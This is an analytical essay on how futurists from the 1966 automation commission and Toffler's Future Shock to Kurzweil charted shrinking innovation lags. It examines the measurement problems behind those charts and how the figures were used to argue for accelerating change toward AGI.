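# Charts of shrinking innovation lags in futurist writing, from Future Shock to the singularity

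## What is an innovation lag, and why do futurists chart it?

An innovation lag is the time between two dated stages in the life of a technology, such as the discovery of a principle and the first sale of a product that uses it. Since the 1960s, futurists (writers who forecast long-run technical and social change) have arranged such lags by date and argued that newer technologies have shorter ones. They offer this shortening, or lag compression, as evidence that change is accelerating.

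Most people know the claim from comparisons of household goods. In *The Economy at Light Speed*, an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Cox and Alm (1996) counted the years from each product's invention until a quarter of Americans had it. Electricity took 46 years, the telephone 35, television 26, the personal computer 16, the cellular phone 13 and the internet seven. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar comparison famous. In a lecture, Kurzweil (2006) said the telephone took half a century and the web seven years. In *Chart of the Week*, written for the Pew Research Center, DeSilver (2014) used a chart of Kurzweil's data from *The Economist* to illustrate ever-faster adoption.

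Cox and Alm, like Kurzweil, say they measure how long the telephone took to reach a quarter of the US population, but their figures differ by about fifteen years. The lag is longer still with a higher threshold. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), landlines did not reach 80% of US households until the 1960s, nearly ninety years after the telephone was invented in 1876.

### Where the clock starts and stops

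Economists commonly divide the life of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy*, a National Academies chapter from the 1980s, defines invention as the discovery of an advance and its translation into a prototype. Innovation turns the prototype into something a firm can sell, and it ends with commercial introduction. During diffusion, users adopt the product. For the transistor, invention ran from the late 1930s, when Bell Telephone Laboratories began basic research in solid-state physics, to the first working model in 1947. Innovation took until 1954, when Texas Instruments introduced the silicon junction transistor. Diffusion was still going on three decades later.

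The start and end of a lag are rarely that clear. Products change as they spread. The personal computer has little in common with the mainframes of the 1950s, so anyone timing the spread of "the computer" has to decide which machine to count from. Researchers can't simply look up the end date either. The National Academies chapter notes that the United States and most other industrial countries do not systematically collect figures on how fast particular technologies spread.

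Television is a good test of how much the dates matter. John Logie Baird produced the first working set in 1926, and Cox and Alm's lag of 26 years puts a set in a quarter of homes in 1952. McGraw-Hill Education's *We've Gotta Have It* (2013) has ownership at 0.05% of US homes in 1946, 56% in 1954 and around 90% in 1962. Combining the two gives six different lags for one product, in years:

| Counting from | To a quarter of homes (1952) | To 56% of homes (1954) | To about 90% of homes (1962) |
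|---|---|---|---|
| 1926, the first working set | 26 | 28 | 36 |
| 1946, when one home in 2,000 had a set | 6 | 8 | 16 |

None of these figures is the true one. A lag counted from 1926 includes two decades in which hardly anybody owned a television. Starting in 1946 makes television look faster to catch on because it leaves out those decades, when engineers were already improving it. A table in Caslon Analytics' *Communications Revolutions*, credited to the US Commerce Department, gives another figure of 13 years for television to reach an American audience of 50 million.

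The internet's start date is just as flexible. Cox and Alm use 1991. *Drop Everything You're Doing* starts from the government research network of the 1960s, and on that count most American homes still lacked the internet after thirty years. If television is dated from 1946 and the internet from the 1960s, the familiar ranking reverses, because television reached a quarter of homes in six years and the internet needed decades. That comparison is unfair in the same way as a chart that dates one product from its development in the laboratory and another from its first sale. A reader who sees only the finished curve cannot tell which starting points the chart used.

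Cox and Alm count from two different starting dates in the same essay. They give the video recorder a lag of 34 years from its invention in 1952. They then note that fewer than 1% of households had one in 1971, the year of the microchip, and that a quarter did by 1986, 15 years later.

The endpoint of the lag also varies by product. For most products in Cox and Alm's table, "a quarter" means a quarter of households. For cars it means motor vehicles relative to people aged 16 and over, and for cellular phones it means phones per registered passenger car. For the airplane, Cox and Alm compare air miles per person with the 1996 level, so its 64-year lag depends on how much Americans flew in the year before the essay came out.

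### Three intervals under one name

The charts that futurists cite measure three different intervals. Frank Lynn's study for a US government commission in the 1960s covers the time from discovery to first sale. Lynn split it into an incubation period, from basic discovery and proof of feasibility to the start of commercial development, and a development period, from then until introduction as a product or process. Robert Young's work at the Stanford Research Institute covers the time from first sale to peak production. Cox and Alm, and later Kurzweil, chart the time from invention to use by a quarter of the population. This is a diffusion lag, the time from a technology's invention or introduction until a stated share of people, households or firms use it.

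One of these intervals can shrink without another shrinking. Suppose firms start selling cruder versions of their products five years earlier, but households still wait until the products work well. The time from discovery to first sale falls by five years, the time from first sale to wide use rises by five, and the public gets the technology when it would have anyway. Peak production can also mislead, since a product can peak early either because everyone bought it quickly or because something better replaced it before most people had bought it.

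The intervals also depend on different people and pressures. The National Academies chapter points out that the inventor often does not develop or market the product, and that adoption depends on costs, uncertainty and regulation in particular markets. Even so, there is some evidence that the intervals are connected. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) studied consumer durables and found that the wait between development and launch was long, and that products with a longer wait also took longer to reach peak sales. (The paper's "incubation time" ends at launch, so it is not Lynn's incubation period.) This pattern across products does not establish whether both intervals shrank from one decade to the next, as lag compression requires.

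### Halving times and logarithmic scales

Futurists usually claim more than a decline. They claim an exponential one, in which the lag falls by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. Take an invented case. A product from 1900 needs 40 years to reach a quarter of homes, one from 1930 needs 20, one from 1960 needs 10 and one from 1990 needs 5. The lag halves every 30 years, so the halving time is 30 years. In symbols, if L₀ is the lag in a starting year t₀ and H is the halving time, the lag in year t is

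L(t) = L₀ × 2^(−(t − t₀)/H).

The halving time can be calculated from two observations by dividing the years between them by the number of halvings. From 1900 to 1960 the lag falls from 40 to 10, which is two halvings in 60 years, so H is again 30. Any two falling points yield a halving time, whether or not the decline is exponential, so testing the shape takes at least a third point. A straight-line decline that also began with 40 and 20 would reach zero for products of 1960, whereas the exponential decline approaches zero but never reaches it.

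On an ordinary graph, the hypothetical lags drop by 20 years, then 10, then 5, and the curve flattens out as if the acceleration were fading. A logarithmic scale removes that impression because it shows equal ratios as equal distances, so the drop from 40 to 20 takes up as much height as the drop from 10 to 5. An exponential decline becomes a straight line, and its slope gives the halving time. If the line bends downward, the halving time is itself shrinking. Kurzweil reads his adoption chart as bending downward and describes the trend as better than exponential.

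The horizontal axis also matters. Kurzweil had published another chart, with logarithmic scales on both axes, on which the great events of biological and technological history fall close to a straight line. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) extended the line to the present and found that epoch-making inventions ought to be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that such a plot cannot validly be extended, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present has no room for the future. He wrote that one may extend a trend on a linear time axis after showing that it will not level off, and he pointed to his chart of adoption times as a version of this trend in that form. Lag charts are of interest largely because they are supposed to show general acceleration in a form that a forecaster can legitimately extend.

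Recent products make that line hard to draw accurately, because the slow ones have not finished spreading when the data are collected and so drop out of the sample. Statisticians call this right truncation. Suppose that in every decade half of all new products take 5 years to reach a quarter of homes and the other half take 25. A researcher who collects the finished cases in 2000 will find an average of 15 years for products introduced in 1950, but only 5 for products introduced in 1990, because the slow half has not yet reached a quarter of homes. The lag appears to have fallen by two thirds, even though products are spreading no faster than before.

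Cox and Alm's table gives the internet a lag of seven years, from 1991 to 1998. They were writing in 1997, when a lag starting in 1991 could have lasted six years at most, so the figure must be at least partly a projection.

### From shorter lags to AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, but the exact standard is disputed. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose scoring AI systems with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general, so matching it cannot show that an AI is. Whether a forecast of AGI by a given year comes true may therefore depend on the definition used.

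The singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence makes change too fast and deep to foresee. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a period of change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. The word comes from mathematics, where 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. Kurzweil uses it loosely, since the growth he describes stays finite and only looks vertical to people living through it. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he dates an AI that can do everything a human can to 2029, and the singularity to 2045.

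The argument from lag charts to these dates starts with Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage helps build the next. Kurzweil uses shrinking adoption times to measure the overall rate of technical progress, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate and says doubles about every decade. If that is right, the coming years will bring far more progress than the same number of past years did. He estimates that progress that would take a century at the current rate will take only twenty-five years.

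That number assumes each decade proceeds throughout at the rate reached at its end: twenty years of progress in the first decade, forty in the second, and another forty in half of the third. With smooth doubling, the same century of progress takes about thirty years. This difference matters less than the premise that the rate doubles every decade. By this reasoning, someone who judges from the present pace of research that AGI is a hundred years off should expect it within a generation.

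Kurzweil expects computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, by the end of the 2020s. He bases that date less directly on adoption times than on trends in computing power and the resolution of brain scans, both of which he says double about every year. He uses the lag chart to persuade readers of a broader claim, that technology as a whole is accelerating and not just computer chips.

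### Chronology of the main works

- **1966.** The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) comes out in February. Congress had asked the commission to assess, among other things, the pace of technological change, and the report includes a table of development times and a figure on diffusion.
- **1970.** Alvin Toffler publishes the book that carries the argument to a general readership: Toffler, in *Future Shock*, draws on the studies of the 1960s. Myers (2023), in *Future Shock Explores the Impact of Change*, dates the book to July and describes it as joint work with Heidi Toffler.
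- **1997.** The Dallas Fed issues its annual report for 1996, with Cox and Alm's essay and table.
- **2005.** Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- **The 2020s.** Writers on AGI return to the law of accelerating returns and to Kurzweil's dates, *Machines of Loving Grace* among them.

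## What did the 1960s studies measure, and what did they conclude?

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964 because it was worried about jobs. American unemployment had risen gradually since the Korean War, and some people blamed automation. The most pessimistic of them expected machines to eliminate all but a few jobs. The Commission had a year to find out, among other things, whether technology was changing faster than before. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM.

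The Commission called it a common belief that things happen faster nowadays. The economist Wassily Leontief illustrated that belief with examples of shrinking lags. He wrote that the steam engine took nearly a hundred years to establish itself, electric power less than fifty and the internal combustion engine thirty, while the vacuum tube was in almost every American home within fifteen years of its invention. The last figure is too low, because the first vacuum tubes date from 1904 to 1906 and regular radio broadcasting in the United States began only in 1920. The Commission's researchers tried to measure the change rather than pick examples of it.

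The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress saw no way to measure technological change directly by counting inventions, so it looked first at productivity. Output per man-hour in the private economy grew by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by about 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of the difference came from farming; without it, growth rose only from 2% to 2.5%, which shortens the doubling time of output per man-hour from 36 years to 28. The earlier period also included the Depression. The Commission considered the increase substantial but too small to fit the idea of a technological revolution.

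The Commission's other evidence came from innovation lags. A discovery has little economic effect until a product based on it is in wide use, so the Commission wanted to know how long that took and whether the lag was getting shorter.

### Lynn's twenty innovations

The main study of lags was Lynn (1966), *An investigation of the rate of development and diffusion of technology*, which covers fields including electronics, plastics, light metals, food, pharmaceuticals, communications and transport. It takes up 65 pages of *Employment impact of technology change* (1966), an appendix volume from the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. In its main report, the Commission reduced the study to one paragraph and a table of means, all in years, for 20 major innovations.

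| Group | Incubation period | Development period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 20th century (1885–1919) | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| After the First World War (1920–44) | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| After the Second World War (1945–64) | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Consumer applications | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Industrial applications | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Private development funds | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Federal development funds | 12 | 7 | 19 |

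The total lag fell by 23 years, or 62%, from the earliest group to the latest. Incubation fell from 30 years to 9, which accounts for 21 of those 23 years. Development rose from about seven years to eight in the middle period, then fell to about five. The Commission nevertheless reported that Lynn had found acceleration at every step, describing development as falling from about seven years to about five and omitting the middle figure.

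The rise from seven to eight years may mean nothing. With twenty innovations spread over three periods, each period has only about seven, so a single project that takes seven years longer raises the average by a year. The same doubt applies to the later fall to five. Lynn's averages are decent evidence that incubation was shorter for the later innovations in his sample, but very weak evidence that firms had become quicker at turning a recognized opportunity into a product.

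The fast groups in the table differ from the slow ones mainly in incubation, the time between a discovery and the decision to build a product on it. Incubation ranges from 9 to 30 years, while development takes between 5 and 8 years in every row. Consumer innovations reached the market 14 years sooner than industrial ones even though they spent slightly longer in development. Federally funded and privately funded innovations both spent seven years in development, so the federally funded ones' whole 12-year advantage came from shorter incubation.

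### When does incubation begin?

Incubation is also the hardest stage to put dates on. Development starts when someone commits money to a reasonably well-defined commercial objective and ends with a launch, so both dates may appear in a company's budgets and announcements. The start of incubation depends on a basic discovery and a proof of feasibility, which can be many years apart.

The transistor shows how much the lag can depend on the starting date. The total lag to the silicon junction transistor of 1954 is about sixteen years if measured from the start of Bell Laboratories' basic research, and seven if measured from the working model of 1947. Someone applying Lynn's definition could defend a starting date near either of these, or one in between, when the physicists understood the principle but had not built the device.

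Dating errors can create a false trend if they differ between old and new innovations. If a researcher instead dated every discovery ten years too early, each lag would be ten years too long, but the fall from the first period to the last would still be 23 years. The errors might differ because historians in the 1960s had had half a century to trace the technologies of 1900 back to their scientific roots, while the discovery that came most readily to mind for a product of 1960 was probably a recent one. A researcher relying on the available histories could therefore find longer incubation periods for older innovations even if people had developed old and new ones equally fast.

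The Commission's chapter doesn't list the twenty innovations or their dates, so its readers had no means of checking for this. Toffler, who later used Lynn's results, names four of them: frozen food, antibiotics, integrated circuits and synthetic leather. One of the four is puzzling. A note to the Commission's table puts the start of commercial development for all 20 innovations between 1885 and 1950, but engineers did not build the first integrated circuits until the late 1950s. Either the closing date in the note is wrong, or Lynn dated the start of that project from some earlier work on miniature electronics, or Toffler took the example from a later version of the study. (He cites a four-page article by Lynn in *Management Review* for March 1967.)

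The closing date matters for the most recent group, which the Commission labels 1945–64. The table does not show which event determines an innovation's period. If it is the start of commercial development and the note is right, the group covers only 1945 to 1950. If it is the year of introduction, the group covers two decades but omits slow projects that had not reached the market by 1964.

### Could the mix of innovations explain the trend?

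Consumer innovations took 20 years on average and industrial ones took 34. The combined average will therefore fall if later periods contain a larger share of consumer innovations, even if neither kind has become faster.

Suppose that in every decade each consumer innovation takes exactly 20 years and each industrial one exactly 34. An early group of six industrial innovations and one consumer innovation averages 32 years. A later group of one industrial innovation and six consumer innovations averages 22. The lag appears to have shrunk by ten years, but only because the mix of innovations changed.

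This effect cannot explain all of Lynn's trend. Under those assumptions the average must stay between 20 and 34 years, but Lynn's earliest and latest groups average 37 and 14. Even a complete switch from industrial to consumer goods would account for only 14 years of that 23-year drop. Funding could explain some of the rest, since federally funded innovations took 19 years and privately funded ones 31. If the two differences added together, a switch from privately funded industrial goods to federally funded consumer goods would save 26 years. No real sample would change that completely, and the federal government funded few consumer products, but a partial change is likely. The government paid for far more research during and after the Second World War than before 1920, so the federally funded cases probably belong mostly to the later periods.

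That also makes the funding comparison hard to interpret. If lags did shrink over time and the federal cases are mostly recent, federal projects will look fast because they are recent. Separating the effect of funding from the effect of date would require comparing federal and private projects from the same period, and the same is true for consumer and industrial projects. The Commission's table lists only the averages for each grouping separately, without the number of innovations behind them. A fuller table might not have settled the question, because with only 20 cases, several of the combined groups would have held one innovation or none.

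### Mansfield's twelve innovations

Edwin Mansfield, an economist who also wrote a study for the Commission, looked at what happened after a new machine or process came into use. He recorded the share of major firms that had adopted each of 12 important innovations in four major industries by each year between 1890 and 1958. The innovations included the diesel locomotive and centralized traffic control on the railroads, the continuous mining machine in coal, the continuous wide-strip mill in steel and the high-speed bottle filler in brewing.

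The Commission reported that Mansfield found "only a slight and unclear tendency" for innovations to spread faster than in the past. The time it took for half the firms in an industry to imitate the innovator ranged from one year to 15. With that much variation, his sample of 12 innovations was too small to reveal a modest trend even if there was one. His result therefore does not show that the speed stayed the same.

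Mansfield also starts counting at a different point from Lynn, in the year when any firm first used the innovation, on any scale. The count for diesel locomotives therefore began when the first railroad used one, however many steam engines it kept. The old and new technologies could coexist for a long time after that. The Commission noted that steam and diesel locomotives did so for at least 30 years, and that the DC-3, an airliner of the 1930s, was still flying in 1966.

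Lynn's and Mansfield's views on diffusion were closer than their headline results suggest. Lynn thought new technologies spread through the economy considerably faster between the wars than early in the century, but only slightly faster still after 1945. The Commission printed no figures for this part of his work. So neither man offered much support for the idea that the spread of technology had sped up sharply in the two decades before the report, when public alarm about automation arose.

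Mansfield also estimated the time from invention to first use, at about 14 years on average. The Commission remarked that his estimates were not very different from Lynn's. This is true of Lynn's post-war group, which also averages 14 years, but the average for his whole sample must be at least 20, because the table gives averages of 20 years for consumer innovations and 34 for industrial ones. Some of the gap may arise because Mansfield counted from the invention and Lynn from the basic discovery, which usually comes earlier. The match with the post-war group does not independently confirm that lags had fallen to 14 years, because Mansfield's figure is an average over innovations from several decades.

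### What the Commission concluded

The Commission accepted that the lag between discovery and commercial use had shortened. It concluded that technological change had sped up in recent decades and might speed up further, but that no sharp break had occurred and none was likely within ten years. It declined to judge whether the computer, nuclear power and molecular biology were more revolutionary than the telephone, electric power and bacteriology had been. It wrote that the evidence was an inadequate basis for sweeping pronouncements about the speed of progress.

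The Commission was just as cautious about the lag studies. It called Lynn's sample "limited" and said a small number of case studies could not be conclusive, though it thought there was certainly evidence of faster development. In a footnote, it explained that it had published the experts' studies because they were valuable, but added that "we endorse the findings of none." This policy applied to all the supporting papers and should not be taken as a criticism of Lynn. So his figures come from a study that a government commission considered and published, but they are not an official finding of the United States government.

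The Commission also argued that Lynn's shrinking lags were quite consistent with the productivity figures. Both changed in the same direction, but Lynn's total lag fell by 62%, while the doubling time for output per man-hour outside farming fell by 22%. The two need not change at the same rate, because productivity also depends on education, equipment and the number of innovations, and an innovation that arrives sooner is not necessarily more valuable. The comparison shows only that a large fall in lags may reveal little about how fast the whole economy changes.

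The Commission based its practical advice on how long the lags still were. It estimated that a major discovery might wait as long as 14 years for even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps another five before it had a large effect on the economy. It inferred that most of the discoveries that would matter economically by the mid-1970s were already in commercial development and easy to identify. Lynn's post-war averages, five years of development and five of diffusion, fit that reasoning, since a technology that was to have a large effect by 1976 should have entered development by about 1966. The weak point is that the Commission treated 14 and five, which are averages, almost as upper limits. An unusually quick innovation could start after 1966 and still have a large effect by 1976. But the Commission's argument runs against the futurist use of the same numbers, because it took a lag of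 14 years as a reason to think that government could see the next decade's technology coming.

Its members drew different lessons from the same studies. Reuther and four others signed the report but regretted that it lacked urgency, noting that the rate of productivity growth had risen by more than 50% since the war. Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty wanted the report to give more credit to technology's benefits. They described automation as a logical extension of 200 years of technical progress, not a radical departure from past experience.

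Bowen and Mangum (1966) soon condensed the report for a wider audience in *Automation and economic progress*, a 170-page book that included selections from the supplementary studies. Howard Bowen had chaired the Commission and Garth Mangum had run its staff. Lynn titled his own short version for managers "Our Accelerating Technological Change".

### Young's household appliances

Robert B. Young, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park, California, wrote about what he called product growth cycles, as a guide for companies planning their growth. His study had no connection with the Commission. The paper is undated, but it must be from 1970 or earlier, because Toffler cites it in *Future Shock*.

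Young measured the time from an electrical appliance's first commercial appearance to the year its manufacturers reached peak production. His older group, which American firms had brought out before 1920, included refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and electric ranges, and took 34 years on average. His later group, from 1939 to 1959, included television, the combined washer-dryer and the electric frying pan, and took only eight. That is a fall of 76%, larger than the one Lynn found in a different part of a product's life. Young considered it a vivid demonstration that the cycle was accelerating rapidly.

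Toffler gives the two averages and the six examples, but not the number of appliances in each group or the figure for any single appliance. He also gives no figure for appliances that came out between 1920 and 1938. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether the time to peak production fell steadily, dropped suddenly after the war, or was already short by 1925.

Historical conditions may have delayed the peak of the older appliances. Most American homes had no electricity in 1920, so refrigerator makers could not sell to them until they were wired. The Depression followed, and in 1942 the government halted production of most household appliances to free the factories for war work. An appliance launched in 1915 with the average lag of 34 years would have peaked in 1949, after both interruptions. Buyers in the 1950s had wired homes and rising incomes, and were already familiar with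 electric appliances. The short lags of the later group may owe more to those conditions than to a general acceleration of technology, and such conditions do not keep improving at the same rate.

The products also differ. A refrigerator was expensive and replaced an icebox that the household used every day, while an electric frying pan was a cheap addition to a kitchen that already had a stove. Production peaks late for anything that nearly every household ends up owning, because manufacturers keep selling to new households and replacing worn-out machines. A product with a smaller market can peak within a few years and then decline. If the later group contained more products with small markets, its average lag would be shorter for that reason alone. And an appliance from 1959 could not have shown a lag of more than about 11 years by the time Toffler's book came out, however slowly it was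 spreading.

Because the average lag is only eight years, a single starting date can change it substantially. Young's later group begins in 1939, when regular television broadcasts began in New York. If he counted television from then, its lag includes the war years, when factories made almost no sets. If he counted from 1946, when hardly any homes had a set, the lag is seven years shorter.

Young's steep fall, Lynn's view that diffusion had sped up only slightly since 1945, and the unclear trend in Mansfield's industries can all be right, although they seem to conflict. Lynn placed most of the acceleration in diffusion before the Second World War. Young compared products from before 1920 with products from 1939 onward, so the fall he found would include any acceleration between the wars. Mansfield studied firms that bought industrial equipment such as locomotives and steel mills. Unlike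 a family buying its first television, such a firm may have had a working older machine to wear out first.

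## How did Future Shock use the figures?

Most people who encountered Lynn's and Young's results did so through *Future Shock*. Toffler, an American journalist, had coined the phrase "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article for the stress people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He spent the next five years on the book, and Random House printed it fifteen times between July 1970 and April 1971. The book is about how people cope with rapid change, so he first had to persuade readers that change was speeding up. He makes that case in chapter 2, and innovation lags are central to it.

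Toffler concedes that nobody can measure change absolutely. He defines its rate as the number of events in a fixed interval, and warns that this requires care in defining the events, choosing the intervals and drawing conclusions. He offers figures from several fields. The world had four cities of a million or more people in 1850 and 141 in 1960. The rich countries' output was growing fast enough to double about every fifteen years.

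Some of Toffler's comparisons depend heavily on the choice of dates. French industrial production rose by 5% between 1910 and 1939 and by roughly 220% between 1948 and 1965. The first period includes a world war and the Depression, and the second includes the recovery from another war.

### A cycle that feeds on itself

Toffler uses the lags to explain why change should keep accelerating. He divides innovation into three stages: a creative and feasible idea, its practical application, and its diffusion through society. Once a technology has spread, it helps people think of new ideas, and the cycle starts again. He cites Lynn to show that the time between idea and application has shrunk, and Young to show the same for the time between application and diffusion. New ideas therefore come sooner, and the whole cycle speeds up.

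This argument depends on diffusion helping to generate new ideas, because shorter lags alone would not produce lasting acceleration. Suppose scientists make ten useful discoveries a year and each takes 40 years to become a product. Ten products come out every year. If the lag falls to 20 years and stays there, the economy still gets ten products a year, each based on a more recent discovery.

More products reach the market each year while the lag is falling. If there are ten discoveries a year, and the lag declines steadily from 40 years for a discovery made in 1900 to 20 years for one made in 1940, then forty years' worth of discoveries reach the market between 1940 and 1960, at a rate of twenty products a year. If the lag then stays at 20 years, the rate returns to ten after 1960. By Toffler's own definition, events per interval, a single fall in the lag speeds up change only temporarily.

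Feedback can make the acceleration last. If each idea leads on average to two more once it has spread, the number of new ideas doubles with each cycle. After 80 years, one idea leads to four if the cycle takes 40 years, and to sixteen if it takes 20. But if each idea leads to only one more, halving the cycle doubles the pace once, and the pace rises further only if the lag shrinks again. The argument depends on how many new ideas a typical technology generates, which neither Lynn nor Young measured.

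Toffler supports this link by arguing that people can combine a new machine with all the existing ones, so the number of possible combinations rises exponentially while the number of machines rises arithmetically. The mathematics is right, since ten machines can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and eleven can form 2,036. Most of those groups would be useless, though, so the number of dead ends doubles too, and somebody has to find the good combinations. Making those work also takes effort. In Toffler's example, the space program, engineers linked computers with sensors, communications equipment and power sources, and he notes that engineers have to alter machines to make them work together.

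Toffler adds that machines change how people think. His examples are the clock, which came before Newton's picture of the universe as a mechanism, and the computer, which had prompted new theories of memory, learning and decision-making. Both are plausible cases of the spread of a technology leading to new ideas, but neither shows the rate at which this happens.

Toffler calls knowledge the fuel of this engine, and to show its growth he repeats the common observation that 90% of all the scientists who ever lived are now alive. Steady exponential growth keeps this share constant. If the number of scientists doubles every fifteen years and each lives for fifty years after entering the profession, 90% of all the scientists who have ever lived will be alive at any given time. The statistic would have been just as true in 1870, so it does not show that the percentage growth rate has risen.

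His other figure is for the discovery of chemical elements. People knew eleven before Gutenberg. Toffler counts some seventy more in the next 450 years, or about one every six years, and then one every three years since 1900. The pace appears to quicken only because the 450-year average includes long stretches in which chemists found almost nothing. They discovered about fifty elements in the nineteenth century, or one every two years, so the pace had slowed by the time he was writing.

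### What Toffler kept and what he left out

Toffler accurately reported the studies' figures for how much the lags fell, "more than sixty percent" for Lynn's innovations and more than 76% for Young's appliances.

Toffler gives both of Young's averages but only the percentage reduction for Lynn, so readers don't learn that the post-war innovations still took 14 years. A 60% cut could shorten a lag from 100 years to 40 or from 10 to 4, which people would experience very differently. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress had stressed that the lag was "still substantial".

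Toffler's endnote on Lynn cites a magazine article and pages 3 and 4 of the Commission's report. That sentence is on page 3, so it was available to him. Page 4 has Lynn's table, a summary of Mansfield's study of industrial equipment, and the warning about small samples. Toffler uses Lynn's result but mentions neither Mansfield nor the warning.

The omission matters most for diffusion, the second of the two intervals in Toffler's cycle. He writes that its pace "is rising with astonishing speed" and uses Young's study of household appliances as evidence. The two pages he cites also cover Mansfield's unclear trend and Lynn's own view that diffusion had sped up only slightly since 1945. The evidence was divided, but Toffler gave readers only the study with a dramatic result, so anyone who relied on his chapter would think that the researchers agreed.

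Toffler defends his general approach in his introduction, where he says that a writer on the future should take hard data into account where they exist and otherwise use anecdotes, impressions and the opinions of well-informed people. He asks readers to attend to the general theme more than the details, and argues that a theory can be useful without being right. This is a reasonable defense of working with thin evidence, but it doesn't justify leaving out Mansfield's findings, which were hard data and which Toffler had.

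The chapter also makes the evidence seem to come from more places than it did. Toffler never mentions the Commission in the passage on lags. He introduces Lynn as someone who had studied twenty innovations, and Lynn's connection to the Commission appears only in the endnotes. The endnotes also cite another paper written for the Commission as the source of most of Toffler's historical stories.

### The typewriter, the combine and other old delays

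Before he comes to Lynn, Toffler gives five examples of long delays. Engineers first used conic sections two thousand years after Apollonius of Perga discovered them. Ether was first used as an anesthetic centuries after Paracelsus discovered that it could work as one. A harvesting machine of 1836 did not go on sale until the 1930s. A typewriter was patented in England in 1714, a century and a half before anyone could buy one. Canning became important to the food industry a century after Nicolas Appert discovered the method.

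Toffler cites a magazine article by S. A. Goldblith for the canning story. He refers readers to two pages of a November 1965 report to the Commission by Richard Lesher and George Howick for delays in general, and gives no other source for the other four stories. The witness list in the Select Senate Committee on Small Business' *Technology Transfer Hearings* (1967) identifies both men as NASA officials. Lesher was assistant administrator for technology utilization, and Howick directed the division that did this work.

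The title of their report closely follows one of Congress's instructions to the Commission, which was to assess how to channel new technologies into promising directions. Lesher and Howick were therefore advising the government on how to get technology into use, and examples of neglected inventions suited that purpose. Toffler instead used the examples as evidence that delays had once been long but no longer were.

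The typewriter's long delay depends almost entirely on its starting date, and a later date would make it one of the quickest inventions in history. Henry Mill's patent of 1714 describes what his machine would do but not how it would work, and no example survives. The patent does not show that the machine was feasible, so 1714 would not count as the starting date under Lynn's definition. The Herkimer County Historical Society's *The Story of the Typewriter, 1873-1923* (1923) celebrates the invention's fiftieth anniversary and calls Christopher Latham Sholes the inventor. The society had a local interest, since Remington's factory was in Herkimer County, New York. Remington began selling Sholes's machine in 1874, so the lag is about a year from the society's date of 1873. Sholes had patented an earlier version in 1868, which gives a lag of six years.

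The story of the combine has the wrong end date. By the early 1850s South Australia had a horse-pushed machine that clipped the ears off the grain and threshed them in one operation. In an American patent of 1885, Powell placed his invention in "that class of harvesting machines known as headers and thrashers", so machines that cut and threshed grain were already an established type. Californian firms were selling horse-drawn combines before 1890, which reduces the delay from about a century to about fifty years. Smaller combines pulled by tractors reached ordinary American farms in the 1930s, so the figure of a century is closer to a diffusion lag. Toffler's description includes tying the straw into sheaves, which most combines did not do, so Lesher and Howick may have had a narrower type in mind.

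Toffler's canning example also measures the time to diffusion. His century ends when canning had become important in the food industry, though he presents it as a delay between idea and application. Appert published his method in 1810, and by 1813 a British firm was supplying canned food to the navy, so the method reached commercial use within three years.

Ether is his best example. Paracelsus wrote in the sixteenth century that it put chickens to sleep, but surgeons did not operate on patients under ether until the 1840s. The conic sections are his worst example, because Greek mathematicians were studying these curves more than a century before Apollonius. Diocles, who lived at about the same time as Apollonius, was already applying them to a practical problem when he worked out how a parabolic mirror would concentrate sunlight.

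Even if all five stories were accurate, one could not conclude from them that delays had become shorter. When Toffler called long delays "almost unthinkable" in his own time, no twentieth-century idea was old enough to have gone unused for 160 years, as the typewriter had. Slow recent cases were therefore missing from the comparison, a problem known as right truncation. Long delays that ended recently can be found only by starting from the date of application and working backwards. For example, William Grove built the first fuel cell in 1839, and fuel cells were first put to important use 126 years later, aboard NASA's Gemini spacecraft in 1965.

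Toffler took the canning story, an example of an old delay, from Goldblith's article about a newer technology, preserving food with radiation. Inventors patented that idea in 1905, and American regulators first approved it for food 58 years later, in 1963. The technology was still far from common in kitchens when Toffler's book came out.

Some earlier inventions were also put to use quickly. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and doctors were using them to examine patients within months. One could compare X-rays with the fuel cell to argue that innovation had slowed down, and that argument would be no worse than comparing the typewriter with the transistor to argue that it had sped up. A fair comparison has to choose old and new cases by the same rule. Lynn's sample was small, but it at least included innovations from each period.

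The historical record makes it difficult to compare innovation lags across periods. Edgerton (2008), in *Invention*, points out that historians have written about the invention of only some of the technologies that succeeded. Historians writing in 1970 could include ideas from the 1700s that had succeeded after long neglect, but not ideas from the 1950s that would succeed only after 1970.

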